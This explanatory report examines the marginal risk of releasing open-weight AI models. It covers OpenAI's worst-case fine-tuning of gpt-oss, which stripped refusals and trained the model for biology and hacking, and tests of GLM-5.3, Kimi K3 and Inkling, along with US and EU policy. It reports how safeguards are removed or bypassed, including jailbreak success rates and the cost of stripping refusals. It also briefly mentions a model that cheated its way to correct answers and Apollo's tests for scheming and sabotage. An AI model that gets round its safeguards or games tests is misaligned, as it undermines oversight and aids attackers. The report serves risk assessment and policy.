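Developers of open models had typically reported how often the model refused harmful requests, but that rate describes only the released version. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), at the research organization FAR.AI, use "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model stripped of them. They published a toolkit for estimating this gap and tried it on two families of open models, Llama 3 and Qwen.

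Testing a model only as released can greatly underestimate what it could do after retraining. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, gpt-oss scored zero as released because it refused to answer. After OpenAI retrained it, the model scored higher than human experts, whose score was estimated at about 20%.

### The attacker OpenAI assumed

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the test, which five OpenAI researchers ran on the larger of the two gpt-oss models. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good equipment for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialized data, and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This attacker could not have built gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. To simulate the attacker, the researchers trained the model using OpenAI's own best methods.

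The researchers first removed the model's refusals with a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it did about as well as before on a general science test.

### Training for biology

Next, the researchers trained the model to answer biology questions while searching the web, because browsing had raised scores considerably in earlier work. They combined public and internal question sets with exercises in finding errors that another model had planted in laboratory protocols. They added these exercises because the model was furthest behind human experts at this kind of work.

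They then compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get from it with clever prompts.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
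| Practical know-how, multiple choice | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

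Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so an attacker with far less than a million dollars could probably have achieved much of it.

The researchers also tested data filtering as a safeguard. OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and roughly halved several biology datasets. The researchers compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. With refusals removed from both, the two models did about equally well on biology. Halving a dataset still leaves a model much to learn from, whereas the *Deep Ignorance* team removed every document its filter rejected.

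### Training for hacking

For hacking, the researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver exploits a planted flaw to find a hidden string of text. The model had a command line, standard security tools and a browser that blocked sites with the solutions. The final test consisted of five simulated computer networks and harder challenges from professional competitions.

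After the training, the model's score on the professional challenges rose only slightly, by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In the simulated networks, none of the models tested, including o3, succeeded without hints.

Gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser hardly helped either. The model didn't try to use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful with it in only 4%. Most failures had little to do with security knowledge. For example, the model wasted time on slow commands or abandoned a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on long tasks of this kind, which may be why more training on hacking challenges changed so little.

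### OpenAI's conclusion

OpenAI judged the marginal risk of the release to be small. The retrained gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" danger threshold in both fields. In biology, a model crosses that threshold if it gives novices enough help to create known biological threats. gpt-oss might add a little biological capability beyond that of other open models, but on most tests one of them already scored about as well as the released version did without a browser. These findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

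The comparison with open models probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not retrain the other models in the same way. This makes the small marginal risk more believable. But the researchers may also have underestimated how dangerous gpt-oss could become, because their training sets were small, the software around the model was simple, and they didn't try putting the filtered documents back. This casts doubt on whether the model was below the threshold.

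They also measured risk only by test scores, so they could have missed the risk added by a model that is unusually easy to fine-tune or run but scores no higher than its rivals. They warned against relying on marginal risk alone, because small increases accumulate.

### What has changed since August 2025

The open models in OpenAI's comparison are now far behind the best open models. Releasing gpt-oss today would add almost no risk in biology or hacking, but that does not make the models that overtook it safe. The progress of open models is clearest in hacking, the skill Moonshot tried to limit in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

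There is less public evidence about open models in biology. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 could help a moderately resourced state program develop weapons of mass destruction. Open models follow closed ones closely, so the best of them have probably surpassed Opus 4.6 in general ability since then. Only testing each model can show whether it also matches Opus 4.6 in biology. OpenAI's researchers had warned that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High threshold.

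A worst-case result can also become outdated even if no rival model appears. People keep finding better training methods and better tools for running models, and they can apply both to old weights. OpenAI measured how capable its own staff could make gpt-oss in the summer of 2025, but an attacker in 2027 may be able to do more with the same weights.

### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's AI company, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company was focusing on customization instead of trying to beat OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks. The company runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker, so its main customers are people who retrain models.

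About two weeks later, Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explained how the company decided the release was safe. Inkling was not among the most capable models, so the main question was whether it would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company's own tests covered dangerous knowledge in areas such as biology and hacking, ordinary requests for harmful content, and harmful prompts, which could include images or audio, in 17 languages. Inkling's results were similar to those of other open models.

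Four outside organizations tested Inkling before its release. FAR.AI looked for dangerous capabilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Scale AI looked for more general misuse. Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model itself, rather than misuse by people.

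Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to find Inkling's worst-case capabilities. According to the company's *Inkling Model Card*, the tests for weapons and hacking included versions of the model with refusals suppressed. The company concluded from this work that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

The comparison does not show how dangerous the existing models are. Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, ease of customization or accessibility could make an existing capability easier to use. OpenAI's researchers had acknowledged roughly the same gap in their own study.

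### The case for staged release

Defenders need to work with a capable model to prepare for it, but every increase in access also lets in more people who might misuse it. Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages, such as a monitored API, fine-tuning on the company's own servers, and early access for vetted defenders. At each stage, it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A model it holds back might become safe enough to publish once defenses have improved.

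The company applied this policy to its next model. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), dated November 5, announced that the model was available through Tinker with closed weights. The company intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety tests. Customers could fine-tune the model immediately but could not download their fine-tuned versions until the company published the weights.

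One week is very little time to learn how people might misuse a model, so the value of this stage depended mostly on the outside tests. The company could not rely on its July results alone, because the new model was much more capable. In *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Artificial Analysis put it 18 points above Inkling-Small on its index, at 31, and expected it to become the highest-scoring open model from outside China. But DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which anyone could already download, beat it on four of the five coding tests where Thinking Machines reported scores for both models.

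### Capability, uplift and harm

OpenAI's study measured what a model can do in a test, but OpenAI's danger threshold for biology is about how much the model would help a novice, and the public mainly cares whether anyone gets hurt.

| Measure | How to find it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Give the model questions or tasks | Whether a person could make use of the answers |
| Uplift | Compare people with and without the model | Whether they would attempt the crime and complete the rest of it |
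| Harm | Count victims or losses | What would have happened without the model |

In a hypothetical example, a new open model answers 70% of the questions on a test, and the best existing one answers 50%. People using the existing model complete a planning task 40% of the time, and those using the new one complete it 44% of the time. The uplift is only 4 percentage points because users ask poor questions and overlook good answers. The rest of the crime, which neither model helps with, succeeds 5% of the time. The 20-point gain in capability therefore raises the overall success rate by only 0.2 percentage points, from 2% to 2.2%.

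A small improvement on each step of a task can greatly increase the chance of completing the whole task. Suppose an intrusion takes 20 steps, all of which have to work. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the intrusion 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 95% per step, it completes the intrusion 36% of the time. A benchmark of single steps would show a gain of five points, although the model had become about three times as likely to complete the intrusion.

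The evidence on biological uplift has become more worrying since early trials by RAND and OpenAI found no significant advantage over the internet alone. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and UC Berkeley. Novices with access to several leading models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only internet search.

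This is strong evidence that models now help beginners answer such questions. It is weaker evidence that models help them make weapons, since answering a question is much easier than doing the laboratory work. The models Zhang names were closed, so the trial doesn't show what an open model adds for someone who could already use closed ones.

Nobody can check the last step for biological weapons by waiting for data, because attacks are very rare and a single one could be catastrophic. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Data on fraud, however, already exist, because fraud happens every day and banks and police count the losses.

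### How the result depends on the attacker

Gpt-oss's results on questions about biological threats depended on what the attacker could do. The model refused and scored zero when someone simply typed in the questions, but it answered someone who could remove the refusals. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker could also pay for specialized training.

The number of attempts an attacker can make also matters. OpenAI's researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. An attacker searching a private copy of some open-source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network would probably set off an alarm long before the last one.

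Zhang proposes that, before running a test, developers describe the attacker using six attributes, each with four or five levels. The levels draw on research into terrorism, biological weapons and computer crime. Zhang assigns levels to two imagined attackers.

| Attribute | Radicalized graduate researcher | Criminal hacking group |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Can run a model independently | Can build automated workflows around models |
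| Knowledge of the field | Some specific expertise | Basic concepts |
| Organization | One person | Five people with an informal leader |
| Infrastructure | A shared university laboratory | Commercial hacking tools and rented infrastructure |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | One day to one week |

The researcher already knows microbiology, so testing whether a model can recite it would reveal little. Zhang suggests testing help with planning, using participants who have real expertise. For the hackers, evaluators should test whether the model speeds up research on a target and lets less skilled people carry out an attack. A developer who described both the researcher and the hackers only as "moderately capable" might run the same test for each and learn little about either.

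The ratings still involve judgment. Zhang says the researcher has little experience with AI beyond consumer chatbots, which would fit the lowest level of technical skill better than the second.

Neither of these attackers could fine-tune a model, since Zhang reserves that for the fourth level, "expert". With open weights, though, they may not need to, because they can download a version an expert has already modified. A test that limits each imagined attacker to their own skills would miss this. The fourth level is also very broad, covering both OpenAI's attacker with a million-dollar budget and a hobbyist who trains a LoRA add-on in an afternoon.

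Few developers describe an attacker in this much detail. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve companies as of April 2026. Magic, a coding company, described its attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and the policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker in the areas Zhang studied. Major developers of open models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had mostly published no such policies, although they have the least control over their models after release.

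Testing only the strongest plausible attacker is a reasonable shortcut if the result is reassuring. If a million dollars of extra training adds little harmful capability, a poorer attacker will probably also gain little from training. If the result is alarming, the developer still has to find out how many people could repeat it.

### Private data and fraud

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss covers only biology and hacking, and OpenAI did not fine-tune the model on private data to see whether it would become better at fraud. Thinking Machines describes versions of Inkling with suppressed refusals for weapons and hacking, but does not mention fraud when discussing them. Another developer may have run such a fraud test without publishing it.

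The omission follows from what developers aim to prevent. Nearly all the safety policies in Zhang's survey set thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because these could cause mass casualties or enormous losses. A single fraud does far less harm, so a model could make fraud much more common without crossing any of those thresholds.

General misuse tests are unlikely to fill the gap, because they mostly check whether a model complies with harmful requests, and a fraudster's requests can look innocent.

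Cost is a minor obstacle. The *Panza* experiments showed that training a model to imitate someone's email takes a tiny fraction of the seven-figure computing budget that OpenAI assumed. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits for safety research on open-weight models, and these credits could pay for the training. To estimate marginal risk, a developer would also have to test an older open model on the same mail, and would find it harder to recruit volunteers than to pay for the trial.

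## Hacking ability in the open models of 2026

Hacking is the best available test of marginal-risk reasoning near the frontier, because open-weight models came close to the best closed ones in 2026 and two governments measured the gap. Most of the evidence concerns two models from the Chinese company Z.ai, which published the weights of GLM-5.2 in June and those of GLM-5.3 around the end of August.

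### The lag in mid-2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its first estimate of open models' lag in hacking ability in July. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and several closed models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

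The testers measured each open model's lag by finding closed models with similar scores and counting the months between release dates. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

A second test used a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers. Attacking it takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when new.

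AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released from January to September 2025. On the simulated network, DeepSeek V4-Pro was further behind than the 4-to-7-month range suggests. The institute gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

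The open models were also cheaper at advertised prices. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. These tasks were probably easy, so the ratios may differ on harder ones. Saving nine dollars per task would matter little to an attacker expecting a large ransom, but it would matter more to one attacking thousands of systems.

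The estimate compares open models only with closed models released up to February. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI warned that it could not predict from its result whether open models would make similar jumps.

### American tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, reached a similar estimate. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model level with Opus 4.6, from four months earlier, in hacking and with GPT-5.2, from six months earlier, in overall ability. In June, this model lagged less in hacking than in general ability, the opposite of the pattern in December.

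CAISI found GLM-5.2 clearly weaker than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at hacking. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had described it as rivaling both at carrying out tasks, at roughly half the running cost.

One of CAISI's main tests was ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a flawed copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to make the browser misbehave. The score is the share of 16 milestones the model reaches across all the flaws, from causing a crash to running any code the attacker chooses.

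| Model | Weights | Tester | ExploitBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | CAISI | 21.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | Z.ai | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open | AISI and CAISI | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | CAISI | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | CAISI | 40.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | Z.ai | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | CAISI | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | Z.ai | 76.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | Z.ai | 78.0% |

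Z.ai's scores come from *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The two scores for GLM-5.2 differ by three points, so a gap of that size between results from different testers is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

CAISI tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off. That is the right way to measure their full ability, but it overstates how much help a criminal could get from them.

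GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 questions with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused any of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit.

In July, the two institutes together tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 shortly before its weights came out. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reported that it beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the best closed models. On the simulated network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody had given it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

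Kimi K3 was much weaker at building exploits. It never ran its own code on any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws, while the leading closed models did so on an average of 20. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which did far better than K3 on the company's own exploit test even though Moonshot had withheld hacking data.

### The release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments in the meantime. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay.

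Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 with much more reinforcement learning, including practice at finding security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company wanted to improve the model's coding and flaw finding, but the training also doubled its score at building exploits, which the company did not intend.

The unplanned gain is a problem for anyone who tests weights before publishing them. In July, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 as released. By August, further training of the same weights had more than doubled their exploit score. Only an organization with a great deal of computing power and expertise could have done that training, but any such organization, including a government, could get the weights.

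OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the announcement on August 17 by warning that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai argued that defenders needed the model too. It said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, in software including the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

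Z.ai screens risky requests and monitors the model's work on its own service, Baptista and Chen reported at the launch, but the company acknowledged that it would lose control of how people used the weights. In August the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in *GLM-5.3*, a post in the newsletter *Interconnects*, that such safety measures barely matter if the weights are about to become public, and that if Z.ai didn't publish a model like this, someone else would.

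### Anthropic's study

On September 29 Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview could. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to vetted defenders because it considered that ability dangerous.

*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known V8 flaw in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14%), a difference small enough to be chance. It also reports that, on 100 tasks drawn from open-source projects, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic interprets the gap between GLM-5.3 and the two models that scored zero as a sign that GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold,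 but four successes against none is weak evidence for that by itself.

Other testers' results support the finding that GLM-5.3 was a large advance. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. In a September assessment that Fasano and colleagues quote, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

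Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 on unpublished flaws. One researcher left the model working on a private copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour overseeing it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. The research group Epoch AI reported a similar attack on Firefox with the same model.

The security company Irregular tested longer attacks, which require a model to plan and recover from mistakes. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. This was Irregular's best result for an open model, although *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Irregular had first seen this kind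 of progress in GPT-5.2, a closed model from December 2025, so open models may be closer to eight months behind than four on its scenarios.

Irregular also examined successful runs from a test in which researchers had planted flaws in open-source code. In about 80% of them, GLM-5.3 drew on code it remembered from its training. A model that remembers the original code can spot what somebody changed, but memory helps less with a flaw that was always there. Scores on planted flaws may therefore overstate what the model can do against real software. The browser attacks are better evidence of that ability because those flaws were new. Closed models had benefited from memory in the same way, so the problem is less serious for comparisons between models.

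Fasano and colleagues' most serious criticism is of GLM-5.3's safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past them between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on safeguarded Claude models. Irregular's testers also met no refusals from GLM-5.3, so there is evidence from outside Anthropic that its safeguards are weak, but the claim about Claude relies on Anthropic's own account. Better refusals would have protected mainly against casual users, since Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200.

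Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models and lose customers to cheaper open ones, so both gain if governments restrict open weights. Nvidia has a commercial interest on the other side because it sells the chips that people run open models on. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models. The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, accepts that the closed companies have a financial motive but thinks they are right.

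### No attributed attacks

On October 6 Lambert replied in *Interconnects* with *The Cyber Risk Discourse Is Broken*. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and according to Blanco's (2026) summary in *GLM-5.3*, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert added that even an accidental release of Mythos in April would have sped up existing trends rather than caused a sudden break.

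The lack of publicly reported attacks is stronger evidence that none occurred if outsiders are likely to trace an attack to the model. Someone might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that criminals have used GLM-5.3 for a serious attack. If investigators would publicly trace such an attack to the model within a month 90% of the time, a month without such a report should lower the estimate to about 9%. If they would trace it only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 47%.

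The true rate is probably closer to one in ten. Z.ai cannot search the logs of a privately run copy, and investigators usually cannot tell from an exploit which model helped write it, though they sometimes get lucky. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a young hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Researchers learned which models he used because they obtained his working files, which he kept on a hijacked computer along with his résumé. Someone using an open model could expose himself in the same way, but he would leave much less evidence if he were careful.

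A month is also a short time, because attackers have to choose a target, break in and do the damage, and then the victim has to notice and investigate.

Lambert's argument is stronger as a reply to predictions of disaster. If criminals had used GLM-5.3 to disable hospitals or banks across a country, people would have noticed even without knowing which model was responsible. Nothing like that had happened by early October, which is evidence against the most alarming forecasts. It is only weak evidence against a moderate rise in ordinary break-ins, which could easily go unnoticed among the many that happen anyway.

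Later that month, programmers and security companies disclosed so many critical flaws, including in the code-hosting software GitLab, that people began calling the month "Black October". Thieves then stole billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On October 30, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier post, but admitted to being nervous about it and to not being a security expert. Lambert also conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how companies maintain software.

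Neither event shows that GLM-5.3 did harm. People often disclose flaws so that others can fix them, and defenders were also using AI to look for flaws. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea for the Binance theft. According to The Jerusalem Post, security executive Ori Segal said the only AI involved was one of Binance's own tools, which the thieves had hijacked. The theft also took months to prepare, which is another reason not to expect much evidence within five weeks of a release.

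In August, Axios reported that the security company Dream had traced an automated attack on Taiwan's government to open-source AI agents. An agent is a program that directs a model, so this does not establish which model the attackers used. The attack came before the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

Even a confirmed attack with GLM-5.3 would not settle its marginal risk, because the attackers might have succeeded with something else.

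### What GLM-5.3 added to earlier open models

GLM-5.3 was clearly better than the open models already published at turning a browser flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3, whose weights came out a month earlier, built no complete exploits in 41 tries. At GLM-5.3's success rate in Anthropic's test, it would have built about five. The two tests may have differed in setup, but a model as good as GLM-5.3 would be unlikely to build none.

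That ability matters less for everyday crime. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most criminal groups. They gain more from a private agent that helps with many tasks, and GLM-5.2 was already good enough for that. If so, much of the added harm from ordinary break-ins came with GLM-5.2's release in June, and GLM-5.3 mainly added harm from attacks that depend on new or recently fixed flaws.

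### What it added to closed models

Closed models had already helped criminals a lot with easy attacks. Uren describes an unskilled hacker who used GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 in more than 1,000 sessions. GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, but he got what he wanted each time. An equally capable open model would have given him little more than privacy and lower costs.

The baseline is different for hard attacks. Mythos Preview could build browser exploits in April, but criminals could not simply sign up for it. OpenAI and Anthropic also require organizations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. If those controls work as well as Anthropic's tests suggest, the release of GLM-5.3 gave the public an ability that developers of closed models had mostly withheld.

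### What it added to human skill

Expert hackers could build browser exploits and break into company networks long before 2026. A government's hacking unit therefore gains mostly speed from GLM-5.3, while someone who could not do the work at all gains much more.

A full run on the simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, which allows a rough estimate of the saving. If a model with Kimi K3's one-in-ten success rate cost about $50 a run, a completed attack would cost about $500 on average, the same as paying an expert $25 an hour for 20 hours. That is cheap for expert work, but not extremely cheap. The larger change is that the attacker no longer has to find an expert willing to commit a crime, and can run many attacks at once.

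A working exploit is also only part of an attack. Lambert points out that in the Firefox example, the attacker still has to get people to visit the malicious page. GLM-5.3 may help with that too.

### What a lag of a few months is worth

Mythos Preview appeared in early April and GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, so open models took under five months to repeat one of the largest jumps in hacking ability. AISI calls this lag "preparation time" because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before everyone has a similar tool. Anthropic's vetted partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

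Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. In Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, the median time from a finished Firefox fix to its release was 19 days, which is fast. Companies often take many weeks or months to fix flaws in their own systems.

Suppose defenders have a head start of 120 days. They need 30 days to find a flaw, 30 to write the fix and 19 to release it, which leaves 41 days for users to install it. A browser that updates itself will be safe in time, but a company that takes 90 days to install updates will be exposed for 49 days. With a head start of seven months, the same company would have finished more than a month before it ran out.

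Z.ai's two-week delay was shorter than the median time Firefox takes to release a fix after it is written. Even if a partner had found a flaw and written a fix on the first day, the weights would typically have come out before the fix. Mozilla can release urgent fixes faster and has moved to roughly weekly updates, so the delay could still have helped with a few of the worst flaws, but it could not have done much for software with slower release schedules.

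The lag between public releases may understate how long closed developers have had an ability. In the August post, Lambert estimated that Z.ai releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. Those months help defenders only if the developer lets them use the model before its release.

Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. ExploitBench tests almost exactly this situation by giving the model the patch along with the flawed program. As open models get better at the task, companies that install updates late face more danger from flaws that defenders found first. Defenders' head start does not protect devices that no longer receive updates, such as old home routers.

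## Rules for developers, hosts and people who fine-tune

A government can stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, but it cannot take back copies once the weights are public. It can still regulate the websites that host the files, the companies that rent out computers to run the model, and the people who modify or use it. These rules reduce different parts of the marginal risk, and some reduce almost none of it.

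### NTIA's case for monitoring

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that called for a study of open weights. The resulting report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), counts a risk as marginal only if it goes beyond the risks from closed models and other technology. The risk must also come from future open models and exceed the risk from open models already released, because restrictions work best on weights that nobody has published yet. This additional risk is hard to estimate because most research covered models that were already public.

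NTIA concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to leave open weights unrestricted for the time being and to monitor them by supporting research, requiring audits where appropriate, and tracking how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. If the risk grew, the government could restrict a class of models.

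Monitoring helps prevent misuse only if officials notice a dangerous ability in closed models and act before an open model matches it. They currently have a few months to do so.

The study also left out models with fewer than 10 billion weights. NTIA thought that help with phishing and similar deception might be the largest near-term cyber risk of open weights, but *Panza* imitated people's emails using a model with only 8 billion weights. NTIA also noted that people make AI sexual images with models far below its cutoff. A restriction based on this definition would therefore miss much of the misuse in which fine-tuning on personal data matters most.

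### US policy since 2024

President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the new administration's policies that year reflected a concern that regulation could hinder AI development. Trump changed course somewhat in June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order asks developers to let the government examine certain models for 30 days before other trusted partners get them, though developers can decline. Officials use a classified test of hacking ability to select the models. An earlier draft of the order reportedly asked for up to 90 days.

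Ten days later, the Commerce Department acted much more forcefully toward a closed developer, telling Anthropic that giving any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 required an export license (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide. No order could have disabled weights that people had already downloaded.

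In August the White House outlined the promised review to AI companies. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the review would exclude open models. China's state news agency, 新华网 (2026), added in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* that open models might lose the exemption if their abilities jump. The administration had still not published the framework in October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, so outsiders could not be sure which models it covered.

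The exemption probably does little harm at the moment. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, is weaker than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which people could still download if Ergo were held back. The exemption would matter a great deal if an American company were about to publish weights for a model much stronger than any existing open one, because a review before release matters most when nobody can recall the weights.

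### Open models under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on a model's provider, normally the organization that develops the model and offers it in the EU under its own name. These duties depend partly on the amount of computation, measured in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives the main thresholds.

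| Computation | Consequence |
|---|---|
| More than 10²³ FLOP to train a model | It usually counts as general-purpose, and its provider has basic duties |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model | The Act presumes that it poses systemic risk, which brings extra duties |
| More than a third of the original training computation to modify a model | Whoever modified it becomes a provider |

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source license and don't make money from it don't have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. Those based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. All of them still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

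This relief does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their providers have to run adversarial tests, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The European Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models, so providers cannot rely on efficient training to avoid these duties.

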